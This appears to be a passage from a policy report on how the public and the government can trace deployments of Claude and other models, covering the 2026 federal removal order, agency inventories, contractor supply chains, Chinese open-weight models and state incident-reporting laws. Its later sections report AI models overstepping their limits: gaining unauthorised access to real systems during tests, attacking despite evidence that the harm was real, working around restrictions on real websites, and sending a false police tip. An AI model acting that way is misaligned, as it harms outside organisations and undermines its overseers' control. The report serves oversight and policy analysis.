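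The Treasury Department's inventory, by contrast, did not mention Claude. After the order, a spokesman told FedScoop that roughly 100 Treasury engineers had been using Anthropic's products to write code. The omission may have been lawful, because OMB lets agencies declare code generation by category instead of describing each use. But the public learned of this use only because the department had to stop it.

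Press coverage filled some of the gaps. On the day of the order, Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) compiled a list from public reports. It included Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where Claude was available to a staff of nearly 10,000, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which had used Claude to help plan a drive on Mars. Agencies like to publicise impressive uses such as the Mars drive, so news reports probably cover these more than routine ones.

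### Claude inside other companies' products

The Department of Veterans Affairs used Claude to help review possible cyberattacks, but its inventory attributed the tool to Andesite AI rather than Anthropic. Andesite reached Claude through Bedrock, an Amazon service that gives customers access to several developers' models. An outsider could trace this use to Claude only because an official had written "Claude Sonnet" in the tool's description.

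Agencies often leave out even the vendor's name. AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* found that agencies had filled in the vendor field for only 115 of the 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory, and some of those entries were placeholders such as "Law Enforcement Sensitive". Many of the blanks may be legitimate, since an agency that built a system itself has no vendor to name. But an in-house system can also run on a model rented from an outside developer, and a blank field leaves that developer unidentified.

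The model behind a government chatbot can change while the product's name stays the same. Thousands of State Department employees use StateChat, which relies partly on Palantir's software, to summarise, draft and translate. According to Defense One (2026), reporters obtained an internal document showing that the department had moved StateChat from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The new model's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's, so a diplomat asking about a recent change of government could have got a worse answer after the switch.

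Claude's use was hardest to trace on the military's classified networks. Axios reported that Claude ran there through Palantir, so the award records for that work would name Palantir and describe its software. Even with every public Palantir record, a reader could not have told which orders involved Claude. The security paperwork had the same problem, since one of Anthropic's federal security authorisations was also through Palantir, according to The Hill's *Nobody really knows* (2026).

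Most public information about the classified uses came from leaks. A source told CBS News that Claude's main military task was sifting through large numbers of intelligence reports (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). CBS also obtained a March 6 memo that ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products from key systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. The memo is weak evidence that Claude was running in all of these systems, because an official who didn't know where a product was in use would sensibly tell everyone to check the most dangerous systems first.

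The table summarises where the main uses appeared.

| Use of Claude | Award data or inventory | How the public could connect it to Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon prototype agreement | Award record under Anthropic's name | Search for the company |
| HHS staff chatbot | Inventory | Search for the model; press reports |
| Two NASA chatbots | Inventory, with the version | Search for the model |
| Veterans Affairs cyber tool | Inventory, attributed to Andesite AI | Search for the model, but not by vendor |
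| Treasury coding tools | No mention of Claude in the inventory | Spokesman's statement after the order |
| Classified military systems | Award records under Palantir's name | Leaks and press reports |

### How long the government's own search took

Agencies could cancel their direct subscriptions almost immediately. Less than an hour after Trump posted his order, HHS told its AI leaders that Claude would be shut off. Thousands of employees had a few hours to save their work, and an HHS official told The Hill that people lost chats and code.

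Finding Claude inside other systems took longer. The following Monday, HHS told the technology chiefs of its divisions to start identifying which systems depended on Anthropic. By March 18, nearly three weeks after the order, some agencies were still reviewing their use. The Energy Department, whose laboratories work with Anthropic on nuclear risks and scientific research, said it was examining all its existing contracts.

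Part of this delay came from confusion about the order. Several technology officials told The Hill that they had received no formal guidance beyond the president's social media post, and some did not know whether the order covered contractors' own use of Claude. A court paused the order on March 26, and GSA (2026) restored Anthropic to its catalogue and its AI platform. Civilian agencies no longer had to finish the search, so a complete list of their uses may never have existed.

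The Pentagon continued, and its deadline moved twice. The dates come mainly from Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026):

- On February 27, Hegseth allowed six months for removal, which would have ended on August 27.
- On March 6, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave everyone 180 days, until September 2.
- On April 2, Davies issued an almost identical memo that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to September 29.
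- On May 21, the Air Force issued its own order, less than a page long.
- On July 9, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove them by September 1.

The July notice set a reporting date five months after the original order, though some of the laboratory's contractors had heard earlier. Because staff spent much of that time writing and passing on instructions, the dates indicate how long the military might take to find a model after a safety warning if it used the same chain of command, rather than how long the search itself takes.

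The search also depended on companies knowing what was in their software. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that the March memo gave contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors, which then had to certify that they had complied. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that most vendors would find it really hard to certify compliance for their entire supply chain. For example, they might have trouble ruling out open-source code that originally came from Anthropic.

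Contractors passed the job on to their suppliers. In April, the drone maker General Atomics told its suppliers to review their orders and comply, and warned that it might ask them for confirmation (*General Atomics' GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic (2026)*). Those suppliers would have had to ask their own software vendors. The law firm Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* advised contractors to check whether Claude was embedded in other companies' platforms.

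A contractor that doesn't know its help-desk software uses Claude will report in good faith that it has none. The Pentagon collected contractors' answers through an online form and does not appear to have published the totals by early December 2026. The exercise may have produced the best record anyone has of where a frontier model is used in the defence industry, but it was done only once. To keep that record current, the Pentagon would need something like the list of AI systems in GSA's draft clause.

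### How the public records changed afterwards

In early March, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) posted a new version of its inventory without Claude. The earlier version had listed the model as a tool for summarising, drafting and "decision support" that was still in a test environment. According to FedScoop, the new version added Google Maps, Waze and the Apple iPhone, all backdated to earlier quarters. OPM could have kept the history by marking Claude as retired. Anyone who first looked at the inventory in April would not have learned from it that OPM staff had been trying out a frontier model.

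A much better record appeared in October, when HHS posted a notice that it planned to give Anthropic a contract without competition. The notice named Claude and listed its uses, including chat, drafting, summarising and data analysis. The $1 deal was about to end, and HHS needed a temporary contract until it could hold a competition. According to *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (Alder, 2026), HHS argued that only Claude could meet its needs.

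That argument is hard to accept. HHS had switched Claude off within hours in February, and the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, had begun moving its own chatbot from Claude to Google's Gemini. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar, told Alder that the notice described fairly general chatbot services and looked like an admission that the department depended on Claude. The notice was still useful to an overseer because HHS had to explain why no other model would do, which an ordinary order for "enterprise software licences" does not require. But the notice did not make clear which existing agreements it would continue.

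The next price change should also leave more records. On October 27, GSA announced a new agreement that gives agencies 40 percent off Claude and, like OpenAI's, charges them by use. But the number of users will still be hard to estimate, because a small group of heavy users can account for much of the cost. An analyst at the research firm Forrester gave this warning in a blog post quoted in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026).

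### Models that companies download for free

Open-weight models are harder to trace than Claude because nobody needs an account with the developer to run them. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint investigation concluding that American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models was already widespread and that much of it was hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

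The short-term rental company Airbnb told investigators that it ran customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on US servers. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash said they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. Spending figures can therefore be a poor measure of how widely companies use these models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

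DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. That count excludes cheaper ones, much as the federal award database excludes small orders. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, about as long as the Pentagon gave contractors to remove Claude.

The two Republican chairmen behind the investigation want the United States to develop its own open-weight models, and they present these findings as a reason to act. But the companies supplied the facts about use, and they had little reason to exaggerate their reliance on Chinese technology. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reports that a third company, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, also briefed the lawmakers on how it used Chinese models.

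Knowing which model a product is built on matters for safety as well as trade policy. The committees report that the National Institute of Standards and Technology identified a model from the Chinese company Zhipu as the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber operations. They also say that someone could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. A product built on that model might have the same abilities under a harmless-sounding name.

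A federal contractor could build on an open-weight model, as Airbnb does. If it retrained and renamed Qwen, it might describe the product to an agency as its own model. The agency's inventory would then name the contractor, and an auditor would find no payment to Alibaba. Agencies should therefore ask vendors for a product's base model as well as its name. They would still depend on the vendor's honesty, and on whether the vendor had asked its own suppliers.

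### Deployments with no government purchase

Even perfect federal records would not cover private customers such as Airbnb or what developers do with models on their own systems, including models they never sell.

Some of the most worrying behaviour reported in 2026 happened before models were released. In July, Anthropic disclosed that several models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that one of them was an internal research model. Such a model has no customers, so it would never appear in an award record or an agency's inventory.

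Anthropic later studied why this had happened. Researchers edited a transcript to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger evidence that its surroundings were real. It attacked anyway, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. It also found that the models had stuck to their assigned exercises and had not tried to hide what they did. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but it published the transcript so others could check.

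A model can also affect government agencies that didn't buy it. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

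Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. Even if the city had bought Claude for its own staff, the contract terms could not have helped the police, because they would have covered the city's use of the model, not Anthropic's experiments.

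### What state laws make developers report

Three states have imposed duties on developers directly, whether or not a government buys from them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. When a developer releases a new one, it must publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including how far outside evaluators took part.

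The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The largest developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Federal purchasing records contain nothing equivalent, because purchasing rules apply only once there is something to buy.

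New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at about the same time. From 2028, it will also require annual independent audits of large developers, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a first for a state law.

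Of the seven questions, these laws help most with how developers tested a model and what has gone wrong. They cover models that no agency has bought, and the Illinois audits should reduce the need to take a developer's word. They also give general answers about which models are on the market and what limits the developer sets. But they don't require a developer to list its customers, or to describe the tasks and access that each customer gives a model. An inventory entry about a call-centre chatbot can be more informative on these points than a developer's whole safety framework.

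The California law would probably not have required Anthropic to report the false police tip. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially more likely, but a false tip on a website doesn't fit that description. Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models, so this one may have been trained with too little computation for the law to apply at all.

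That high threshold prevents trivial reports from overwhelming the state, but it also excludes near misses, which can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt. A separate, simpler form for unauthorised actions on outsiders' systems would cover cases like the police tip. Developers could file it with the state and send a copy to the affected organisation.

The public will see little of what developers report. California exempts individual incident reports from its public records law, and its emergency office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. A summary without model names would not help an agency check its own systems. A warning that named a version of Claude Sonnet would help Veterans Affairs only if its staff knew that Andesite's tool ran on that version.
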